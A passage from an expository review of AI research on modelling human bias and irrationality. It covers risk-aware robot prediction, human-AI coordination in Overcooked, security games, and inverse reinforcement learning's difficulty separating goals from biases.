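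Ten people then built towers with the real robot. After ten practice rounds, each completed one round with the robot using the noisy-rational model and one with it using the risk-aware model. They built the stable tower in 75% of these rounds. The noisy-rational robot reached for the cup that would start an unstable tower, so it often got in the person's way and had to plan again. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. People also rated the work with it as more efficient, but their preference for it fell just short of statistical significance.

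Participants who chose the stable tower gave up one point on average, a very small error that was still enough to make the robot reach for the wrong cup. People are most likely to pass up the best option when it is only slightly better than the alternative, but their choice may still matter a lot for a system working beside them.

The standard version of prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameter values, would have wrongly predicted that people prefer the unstable tower. It scores that tower 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, because it treats a 20% chance of success as 26%. The risk-aware robot predicted correctly because Kwon and colleagues had fitted the parameters to people's choices. The 1992 values may have failed here because they come from gambles with stated odds, while these participants learned the odds from videos and practice.

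A robot that counted which tower people usually build would also have predicted the stable one. A theory of choice is better than counting only if it carries over to new situations. Kwon and colleagues tested this by fitting both models to 17 people's moves in one maze and using them to predict the same people's moves in another. The risk-aware model predicted better overall. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, while 15 accepted a lower average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. Both choices fit a tendency to overweight small probabilities.

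The maze study is also the only one in which people made a sequence of choices. In all of the studies, the researchers supplied the rewards and probabilities. A car at a real junction would have to estimate how late the other driver is and how much that driver minds being late.

### Working with a partner

Systems trained by self-play, meaning against copies of themselves, have beaten professionals at Go and StarCraft without a model of human error. Carroll and colleagues argue that this works because the games are competitive, so an opponent's unexpected mistakes help the agent, whereas a partner's mistakes in a cooperative game can hurt it. In one of their examples, an agent that plans for the worst case picks a move that guarantees 3 points, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the agent picks a move that would bring both players 8 points if the partner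 responded well, but they get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive the same reward. Self-play agents did very well with each other. But in one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In another, they acted as if everyone would walk round the counter in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

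Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with a simple human model, a neural network that learned to imitate people from about eight recorded games per kitchen. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The imitation was poor in two kitchens, and there the agent did worse because its predictions were wrong. A separate planning algorithm was more sensitive to errors in its human model. It did well with an exact model of its simulated partner but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly off.

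The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the imitation could not do. If so, the people did some of the adapting that the designers wanted the agent to do.

Later work found that an agent can become a good partner without any human data. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that they developed different habits, and saved each one at the start, middle and end of training. The researchers then trained a new agent to work with all of these versions, including the incompetent ones. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than an agent trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred it. When the earlier versions were left out of training,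 the new agent's deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

A varied pool of partners can still leave out behaviour that real people show, because all of these partners learned to maximise the game's score. In a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make, they all make onion soup. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, added partners with randomly chosen hidden goals, such as handling tomatoes. With a scripted partner that only used tomatoes, their agent scored 278, while agents trained on ordinary pools scored 16 to 23 and spoiled the soup with onions. In a study with 60 volunteers, their agent scored 383 in a kitchen with many possible orders, against at most 324 for the others. It had no clear advantage in two of the simpler kitchens, or with people who made onion soup anyway.

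Yu and colleagues call such preferences biases, although someone who likes tomatoes is pursuing a different goal and may not be making a mistake. The difference matters for a system meant to help people get what they want, but it hardly matters for coordination. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a best response under some hidden reward function, so a cook who reaches for tomatoes by taste and one who does so by mistake look the same to the agent.

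More recent systems vary the training further. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), an agent trained with many kinds of suboptimal partner scored higher and collided less often when playing with 40 people. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) estimates its partner's type during the game and adapts to it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). Their agent scored highest with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in, although the researchers had trained most of the competing agents in those kitchens.

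Zhang and colleagues build on a finding by Jha and colleagues that self-play can produce agents that work well with people if training covers enough different kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2019, reasoning that an agent that has to cope with any kitchen might learn more general ways of coordinating. Carroll and colleagues' own result still holds for self-play in a single kitchen, but it does not show that a good partner needs a model of human behaviour.

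General-purpose language models may make the specialised training unnecessary too. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to write programs that play a harder version of Overcooked. The models could test a program only with copies of itself. The researchers then paired programs that the same model had written in separate sessions. In one kitchen, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 218 on average, compared with 23 for the best earlier method. The partners were programs, not people, and Chirra and colleagues describe this kind of success as necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers.

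In all of this work the agent has to cope with a wide range of behaviour, but it can do so without identifying why a partner behaves in a certain way. This approach suits a kitchen, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds and the agent can watch what happens next. It is less suited to a car at a junction, which may not have another chance to observe after a wrong guess.

### Planning against an opponent

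A worst-case plan protects against a clever opponent but may miss the chance to benefit from a biased one. Researchers study this trade-off in security games, in which a defender with too few guards commits to a schedule and an attacker then chooses a target. Applications include protecting wildlife and fisheries.

Suppose one guard has to protect two buildings. The defender loses 10 if the museum is attacked while unguarded, 5 if the warehouse is, and nothing if the attacked building is guarded. The plan that minimizes the worst-case expected loss is to guard the museum two-thirds of the time and the warehouse the other third. The expected loss is then 3.33 whichever building the attacker chooses, so the defender does not need to predict the attacker's choice.

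Quantal response, another name for the noisy-rational formula, is one way to model an imperfect attacker. In this example, knowing about the attacker's noise helps the defender very little. With a rationality coefficient of 0.5, the defender does best by guarding the museum 71% of the time, which lowers the expected loss from 3.33 to 3.28. The worst-case plan makes both targets equally attractive, so noise does not push the attacker towards either.

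A predictable bias helps the defender much more. If the attacker is drawn to the bigger prize and attacks the museum 80% of the time, however well guarded it is, the defender can cut the expected loss to 1 by guarding it constantly. But an attacker without this bias would attack the unguarded warehouse, and the loss would be 5. The defender therefore gains from relying on the human model only if it is more than about 42% likely to be right. Guarding the museum 80% of the time is a compromise, with an expected loss of 2.4 against the biased attacker and at most 4 against any other.

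The argument for worst-case planning is strongest when attackers can learn, because an attacker who discovers the schedule can stop behaving as the model predicts, or fake the bias beforehand. It is weaker when many different people each act once on impulse, because their average behaviour is hard to fake. Real conflicts also complicate the guarantee, because an attacker's gain rarely equals the defender's loss.

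Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, plan against impulsive attackers of this kind. Their attacker moves from place to place, considering only the immediate reward and judging it according to prospect theory. In a small example, two actions are really worth 2.3 and 2.5 to the attacker, who values them at 2.07 and 1.86 and so tends to choose the worse one. The defender distributes a fixed budget, such as police patrol hours, to minimise the attacker's real gains while keeping the chance of an attacker reaching sensitive places below a set limit. The method was tested in simulations that used real-world data, with attackers who had exactly the biases the defender assumed. The simulations therefore show how much the method helps when the defender's model is correct, but not how much harm a wrong model would do.

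A biased person does not always lose to an unbiased opponent. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated players with prospect-theory preferences against players that learn to maximise expected reward, in seven small games. Neither type had a clear advantage overall. The learning players with prospect-theory preferences did badly in a game where both sides want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. They often did about as well as their opponents in Chicken, where the side that gives way loses a little and both lose heavily if neither does. In both games, a non-learning player with prospect-theory preferences had an advantage over the learners, which had to adapt to it.

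A bias puts a person at a much greater disadvantage when the other side has learned to predict it. The reward-maximising players in these simulations had no explicit model of their opponents' biases, whereas the system that Dezfouli and colleagues built had a model of how people respond and succeeded in steering real players.

### What people believe about the AI

People who work with an AI system also have a model of it, and that model can be wrong in predictable ways. In Kwon and colleagues' framework, a designer can assume either that people treat all of the robot's actions as equally likely or that they predict what the robot will do and plan around it. A system has a second-order model if it represents what the person thinks the system knows or intends.

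In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built such a model for an AI that learns from a human teacher. The teacher has a rule in mind, for example that red cards go in bin one, blue cards in bin two and green cards in either. The teacher places one card at a time, the AI comments on what it has understood, and the teacher ends the session once the AI seems to have learned the rule.

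Two biases can interfere with the teaching. Teachers tend to choose cards that resemble the rule, so they keep placing red and blue cards and forget to show that shape and number don't matter. They may also interpret the AI's comments to fit what they expect to hear. The AI considers several models of the teacher, some with these biases and some without, and raises the probability of those that predict the cards the teacher places. If the teacher seems to overestimate what the AI knows, the AI says what it thinks the teacher is trying to convey and names an alternative it cannot yet rule out.

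Callaghan and colleagues compared this AI with two versions that did not model the teacher's beliefs. To make the comparison fair, these versions could also make two comments at once, either when the full system would have done so or at random moments. The 30 teachers whose data they analysed chose more informative cards with the full system and rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for both other versions). But sessions were not significantly shorter, teachers were no more confident that the AI had understood, and many could not tell the versions apart. The researchers attribute this partly to the simplicity of the task.

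Second-order models take a lot of computation because the AI needs a probability for every combination of a possible rule and a possible state of the teacher's mind, including the teacher's beliefs about the AI. Callaghan and colleagues track these beliefs but do not plan several steps ahead with them, and they include only two biases. A household robot would face many more biases, as well as people who change their minds about it from day to day.

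### When a simpler model is enough

The noisy-rational model has one parameter to fit and the risk-aware model has six, only three of which matter when every outcome is a gain. Extra parameters make it easier to fit past choices, but Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with little data could overfit, learning chance patterns that do not recur. In the driving survey and the online tower study, they tested each model on the same choices they had used to fit it, which favours the more flexible model. The maze study is better evidence because it tested the models on new choices.

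Even a model that fits the data perfectly may not show why people chose as they did. The tower builders might value each extra point less, so that x points are worth x^0.88, or they might value points at face value but treat the 20% chance of success as 15%. Models based on either explanation predict that they choose the stable tower. If the unstable tower paid 130 points instead of 105, the first model would predict that people switch to it and the second that they don't. A robot with only the original data has no basis for choosing between the two models.

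A wrong model can also be good enough. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) compared a structured model of human drivers, which builds in assumptions about how people think, with models that learn to predict behaviour from data alone. The structured model should need less data if its assumptions are right, and it often produced useful predictions even when they were wrong. This was partly luck, because its errors happened to matter little for a car that planned only a short way ahead. The learned models sometimes failed to improve even with a lot of data, unless the data came from the right situations.

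These results support starting with the noisy-rational model, particularly where one option is clearly best or the system can quickly correct a wrong guess. They do not support relying on it where people tend to err in the same direction, as they did with the towers. A designer who sees such a pattern has reason to add a bias to the model, and can check whether it helps by changing the payoffs and predicting the new choices before people make them.

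## Working out what a biased person wants

A robot that builds a tower with someone only needs to predict which cup the person will reach for, but a system meant to help people has to infer their goals from their choices. The algorithm by Evans and colleagues treats goals, beliefs and biases all as unknowns to infer from those choices.

### A doughnut on the way to lunch

Suppose a system watches someone walk towards a salad café, stop at a doughnut shop on the way and eat there. It starts with a probability for each of three explanations (the prior), then uses a planner to work out how likely the walk would be if each were true (the likelihood). Someone who prefers doughnuts would probably have gone to another shop nearer the start, so the likelihood is only 0.1. Someone who prefers salad but is present-biased could easily give in at the door, so the likelihood is 0.6. Someone who prefers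 salad and has no such bias would stop only by a rare slip, so the likelihood is 0.05.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Prefers salad, present-biased | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Prefers salad, unbiased | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.18, gives the updated probabilities. The probability that the person prefers salad rises from 0.6 to 0.78, even though they just ate a doughnut.

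A reduced model that omits the biased explanation has only the products 0.04 and 0.02 left, so it puts the chance that the person prefers salad at 0.33. Further observations widen its disagreement with the full model. If the same thing happens on a second day, the full model puts the chance at 0.95 and the reduced model at 0.20. After five such days, the reduced model puts it at 0.03. If the person is a present-biased salad lover, the reduced model becomes more confident in the wrong answer with each lunch.

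The priors also matter, at least at first. Suppose the system initially assigns a probability of one in twenty to the person being present-biased and divides the rest equally between the other two explanations. One walk then barely changes the probability that the person prefers salad, leaving it at 0.53, and a second walk raises it to 0.80.

Evans and colleagues' model does the same calculation with many more explanations. Each one specifies how much the person values each place to eat, what they believe about which places are open, how often they slip, and whether they discount the future. If they do, it also specifies how steeply they discount and whether they are naive or sophisticated about it. The researchers wrote each kind of planner as a short program and used general-purpose software to work out which settings best explain a walk. A designer can add another bias by changing the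 program, without deriving a new inference method.

### Alice, Beth and the human judges

The researchers tested the model in a gridworld, a simple map on which a simulated person moves square by square. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to the café, which leads past the second doughnut shop, where she ends up eating. This makes little sense whichever food she prefers, since the first doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

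Both discount a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). Suppose that k is 1, the doughnut shop is three minutes away and the café is five, ignoring random slips and the nearer shop. When Alice sets out, the doughnut counts for a quarter of its value and the salad for a sixth, so she heads for the café only if she values the salad more than 1.5 times as much as the doughnut. At the shop door, the doughnut counts in full and the salad, now two minutes away, for a third, so she gives in only if she values the salad less than 3 times as much. Her walk therefore implies a ratio between 1.5 and 3. With k = 0.1, she would take the same walk only if the ratio happened to fall between about 1.15 and 1.2.

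The model similarly inferred that Alice either slips very often or is naive, and that if she is naive, she values the café only a little more than the doughnut shop. When the model allowed for false beliefs, Beth's detour had another possible explanation. She might have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop on her route was closed.

In a third test, a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking Beth's route to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise, which also made its predictions about future lunches vague.

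Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people had already seen two lunches that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people saw one of the two walks without that background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation for both the people and the model. The researchers attributed this to the narrow range of values that the temptation explanation requires.

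In the third experiment, 54% of 50 people thought that the person who had eaten doughnuts twice preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, although a share of people is not the same as one observer's confidence. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still counts against the idea that people simply infer preferences from the most frequent choice.

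Agreement with human judges shows that the model's inferences seem reasonable to people, but not that they are correct, because Alice and Beth are drawings on a map and have no real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

What a present-biased person wants also depends on when they are asked. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove limits on what such behaviour can reveal. They give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym, where joining has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit afterwards 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth 1 in advance (−1 − 16/2 + 30/3). Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −1 (−16 + 30/2), so they go home. Evans and colleagues measure preference by the undiscounted values, which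 make the plan worth 13 and imply that the person should exercise, but using this measure is the researchers' decision about which of the two points of view to respect.

### The cost of a wrong model

In a simulation, researchers choose the person's goal, so they can check whether an observer infers it correctly. The experiments in *Human irrationality* generated biased behaviour using planners with the altered Bellman updates, then measured how much probability an observer gave to the true reward function.

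The first set of experiments used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, with 64 possible combinations of values. The observer watched up to 30 steps and updated its probabilities exactly, so any failure came from the behaviour or the observer's model of it, not from approximation.

When the observer treated biased people as noisy-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. As in the doughnut example, if the observer doesn't allow for bias, each observation can move it further from the truth. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a map that has one reward close to the person and another further away. A person who looks only four steps ahead goes to the near reward because they never consider the far one. An observer that treats them as noisy-rational assumes that they compared the two,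 and concludes that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one.

Modeling the bias even approximately avoided much of this damage. An observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for the other, such as a fixed planning horizon for heavy discounting, still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

An observer with the correct model can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In the random problems, this was true for at least one setting of every type of bias except the one based on prospect theory. The advantage grew as the observer watched for longer. At more extreme settings, many of the biases made inference harder.

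Mutual information measures how much a person's behaviour can reveal about their goals:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward function R, and H(R | π) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the person's policy π. If the person would behave the same way whatever they wanted, as a rational person sometimes would, the two are equal and the observer learns nothing about R from the behaviour.

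Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to move into a lane where two slower cars are travelling. The driver's concern for speed has four possible levels, all equally likely at the start. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars at every level. One who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but if they care enough, they try to overtake by going off the road because they don't look far enough ahead to see why this is a bad idea. An observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can therefore learn something about how much they care about speed from what they do.

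Singling out one of four equally likely possibilities takes 2 bits of information. Converted to bits, the measured gain was 1.0 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.8 for those who planned five and less than 0.01 for those who planned seven. The first two figures are about what one would expect if the behaviour sorted the four degrees into two groups, since an even split carries exactly 1 bit and a split of one against three carries 0.81.

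Random slips can be informative for the same reason. In one of the paper's proofs, a person chooses between an option worth some positive whole number and an option worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, so their choices don't reveal how much it is worth. A noisy-rational person takes it with a probability that rises with its value, so that probability identifies the value exactly. The proof assumes the observer knows the probability, but a real observer has to estimate it from choices. With a rationality coefficient of 1, a person takes an option worth 5 about 99.3% of the time and an option worth 6 about 99.8% of the time. Telling these two values apart would take hundreds of observations.

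These advantages all depend on a correct model of the bias. In the main comparisons, the observer knew both the type and the strength of the bias, and in the driving task it knew exactly how many steps ahead the driver planned. Chan and colleagues also tested a standard method that produces a single best estimate of the reward function. Its estimates were much more accurate for drivers who planned three steps ahead than for those who planned seven, but the researchers had started its search at the correct answer. None of the experiments involved real people, who have several biases at once. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

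### Estimating what a driver overlooks

If a person's goal is already known, a system can infer the bias instead. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) does this for biases in attention. Drivers can't keep track of everything on the road, so the driver in the paper's model picks a set of objects to think about and then plans perfectly as if nothing else were there. The driver favors sets that lead to useful plans and contain few objects. Habits also affect the choice. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may pay attention to ice by default, while someone from southern California may overlook it.

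The researchers first used a small driving game in which reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a traffic cone lost 10, and hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the trip. Ice carried no penalty itself but made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to infer each driver's habits from 125 trips.

The estimates were good for ice and cones but less reliable for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that most drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits. Ordinary driving may therefore reveal the least about drivers' habits around the hazards that matter most for safety.

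Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the driver sees everything, so it has to explain driving over ice as a liking for ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested how well this works by giving the standard method the true rewards and letting it add a bonus for driving on ice, with adjustable settings for random slips and discounting. Its best imitation of a driver who overlooked ice was still poor. The imitation sometimes failed to reach the goal, and it largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. At least in this case, no reward function available to the method was a good substitute for the missing bias.

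The method also worked in a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes from recordings released by the self-driving car company Waymo. The researchers simulated 215 drivers, each with habits that depended on how the surrounding vehicles were moving. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover the habits. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the researchers' own model generated the drivers under study. These drivers also decided at the start of a scene what to pay attention to and never changed that decision, whereas a real driver would look up at a sudden movement.

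Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the goal was known, so their method would misjudge the habits of someone who was in a hurry and drove over the ice deliberately. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated goals and habits together, though they studied language models playing games about shared resources. Their method predicted new choices better than methods that assumed optimal planning.

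### People who are still finding out what they like

So far the person has known what they want, even if they failed to act on it. Someone new to a film service may watch comedies, documentaries and horror films before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is about what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences when it sees their choices but not how much they enjoyed them.

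How much an observer can work out about a person's preferences depends on how the person learns. The weaker assumption is that they eventually do almost as well, on average, as if they had chosen the best option from the start. The observer can then identify their favourite by assuming it is whatever they chose last. The observer's total error is at most slightly more than what the person loses by experimenting. But the observer can't learn how the person feels about the other options. Someone who watches a thriller every night may dislike all other films or like them just as much.

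The stronger assumption is that the person follows the noisy-rational formula, using estimates of their own enjoyment that become accurate over time. Every choice then carries some information, even the choice of a less enjoyable film. Suppose someone with a rationality coefficient of 1 has watched thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. The formula puts thrillers 0.69 above comedies (the logarithm of 60/30) and comedies 1.10 above documentaries (the logarithm of 30/10). Early experiments distort these figures, but the error shrinks as they become a smaller share of the record.

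These guarantees are mathematical and were derived without human data. They require the observer to know the coefficient and the person to have tried every option at least once. The person must also keep learning until their estimates are right, which a biased person might not do. Someone who watches one dull documentary and never tries another will look like someone who dislikes documentaries, although they might have enjoyed the next one. A film recommendation service would be wrong to treat the first few weeks of viewing as settled taste, because it might stop suggesting films the person hasn't discovered.

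### How economists approach the same problem

Economists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. They infer preferences from sequences of decisions, often to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the exponential formula of the noisy-rational model.

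Some methods in inverse reinforcement learning, however, interpret the randomness in the formula as error. In dynamic discrete choice, the person chooses optimally but knows something the observer doesn't, so the salad lover who stops for a doughnut may have seen a friend through the window. Both interpretations can give the same probability of stopping, but they have different implications for a system designed to help. The person might be glad of a reminder about the salad if the stop was an error, but the reminder is a nuisance if they had a good reason to stop.

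Most models in both fields also assume rational expectations, meaning that people have correct beliefs about what their actions will lead to. This rules out Beth having thought the noodle shop was open. Economists can drop the assumption when they are confident about the goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players were trying to win and inferred what servers believed about their chances when serving in different directions. Banerjee and colleagues similarly fixed the driver's reward function to estimate what the driver overlooked.

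Methods that assume people are rational can work at a very large scale. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes people prefer, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. But Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from mistaken beliefs or from an inability to find the best option.

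Present bias is one of the few biases that economists have tried to measure in this way. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated people, who foresee their own bias, in situations that offer the same immediate payoff but different futures. Each person has a present-bias constant, b, and an ordinary discount factor, δ, for each period of delay. Such data can usually narrow b and δ down to a few possible pairs in principle, but in practice they give a precise estimate of the product bδ and a poor one of each factor separately. For example, a person with b = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 values next month's reward at 63% of its full worth, and so does a person with b = 0.9 and δ = 0.7. They differ only in how they treat later months (57% against 44% for the month after), which is hard to detect in noisy data.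 But only the first person is strongly present-biased, and so more likely to abandon a plan when the time comes.

Abbring and colleagues therefore recommend looking directly for changes of mind, such as planning to wait for the $110 but then taking the $100. They also suggest looking for people who give up options in advance to protect themselves from temptation. Both kinds of evidence appear in the gridworld, where Alice's path shows that she changed her mind and Beth's detour shows that she expected to change hers. A system given only their receipts could not distinguish temptation from taste, because receipts record where each of them ate but not the route she took.

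## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Alice's route is informative only because Evans and colleagues considered a short list of ways she might plan. If a system allows for every possible way of planning, even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation would not determine their goals.

Suppose someone orders tea every morning and coffee every afternoon. Any pair of a planner and a reward function, R, that produces this policy explains the orders. Here are three such pairs, with what each implies for an assistant that brings the morning drink:

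| Planner | Reward function | Drink to bring |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | Tea is better in the morning, coffee in the afternoon | Tea |
| Always picks the worst option | Coffee is better in the morning, tea in the afternoon | Coffee |
| Follows a fixed routine and ignores rewards | All drinks are equally good | Either |

All three pairs predict the same orders in every café, so observing more orders cannot help us choose between them. The reversed explanation fits anyone's behaviour, because picking the worst option according to −R is the same as picking the best according to R.

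Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Observing behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. They also adapt a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Whatever an AI assistant does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half the largest possible.

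Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of a person's rewards, but this is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change what a rational person prefers. Other ambiguities can be resolved by observing a rational person in enough different environments. Observing the tea drinker in more cafés doesn't help, though, because all three explanations would fit the behaviour there too.

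### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's whole policy is a million bits long. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour can together be much shorter than a million bits. The fixed-routine explanation comes very close to this minimum because it consists of the policy plus a short instruction to ignore rewards. Another explanation that comes very close combines a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the person would do and 0 to anything else with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.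 The reverse, which negates the rewards and has the planner choose the action with the lowest one, is about as short.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a realistic explanation is longer, because it contains information that the policy does not. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to include how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify what counts as rational, which people dispute. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

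The argument assumes that the system knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, so the problem does not come from a lack of data. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a reward function take little code. No agreed definition of "reasonable" rules out a language invented so that the true explanation is a single character. Finally, the argument depends on the claim that realistic explanations are more complex, a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples.

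The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Reversing the true explanation adds only a few bits, so a system can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve this.

A system therefore needs some assumption about planners or rewards that it can't infer from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

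### When a system has to do better than people

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that this ambiguity matters most for a system meant to make better decisions than the people it learns from. He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only had to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, but Christiano considered even this version of the problem wide open.

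Suppose a doctor orders a scan for half of all patients with headaches. A system that predicts the doctor perfectly and acts on its predictions will order the same scans. To do better, it has to know which scans were mistakes. It should order fewer if the doctor overestimates the risk of a tumour, but just as many if the doctor is right to give weight to the patients' peace of mind. Christiano calls the model of the doctor's mistakes "the main affair" because it determines whether the system orders fewer scans.

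Ordinary machine learning doesn't provide a way to train such a model, because it favours whichever model predicts best, and both accounts of the doctor predict the same scans. Christiano expected normal progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, as Centaur and similar models have since begun to do. But these models are trained to predict what people choose, without information about which choices were mistakes. Studying what the brain evolved to do might not help either. Christiano thinks the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue.

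The argument is weaker where somebody can state the goal without inferring it from behaviour. Go programs can do without a theory of human error because the rules define winning. Christiano also accepts that a simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks where people are nearly rational, such as driving. It probably isn't good enough for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread much further and nobody can write down the full goal.

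### Predicting well and inferring badly

A system can learn the wrong values even when its predictions are nearly perfect. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but small errors in how it connects the work to the goal could reduce its accuracy to below 99%. Training only for predictive accuracy would then select the model with the wrong goal.

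In one simulation, a person had nine days to write a paper and put it off until the last possible day. One observer assumed that the person was noisy-rational, while another also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of delay, the first observer was very confident that the paper mattered less to the person than the effort of writing it. When the person finally wrote it, this observer attributed the whole sequence to random noise, and its estimate of the paper's value ended only slightly above where it started. The observer that allowed for discounting never became confident that the person didn't care.

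Present bias is only one thing a model can leave out. Someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it may appear to want to reset passwords. A website may have a long record of a student reading course notes but no record of the exam the notes were for. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions that are closely tied to the goal, such as what happens on day 100. This helps only if the designer already has some idea which predictions those are.

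More detailed data might reveal that a model is wrong, since someone preparing for an exam studies differently from someone who studies for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable but warn against relying on it. In their example, simple models of which word follows which had predicted text better than models based on grammatical structure, even though the grammatical models seemed closer to how language works.

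### Learning the bias from data

Since nobody can list every human bias, a designer might prefer to have a neural network learn how people plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated people. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to separate goals from biases, because it is also true of someone who always picks the worst option. The researchers therefore added one of two assumptions. In one version, they gave the system the person's goals in some of the tasks, and it learned from those how the person plans. In the other, they gave it none of the goals but assumed that the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

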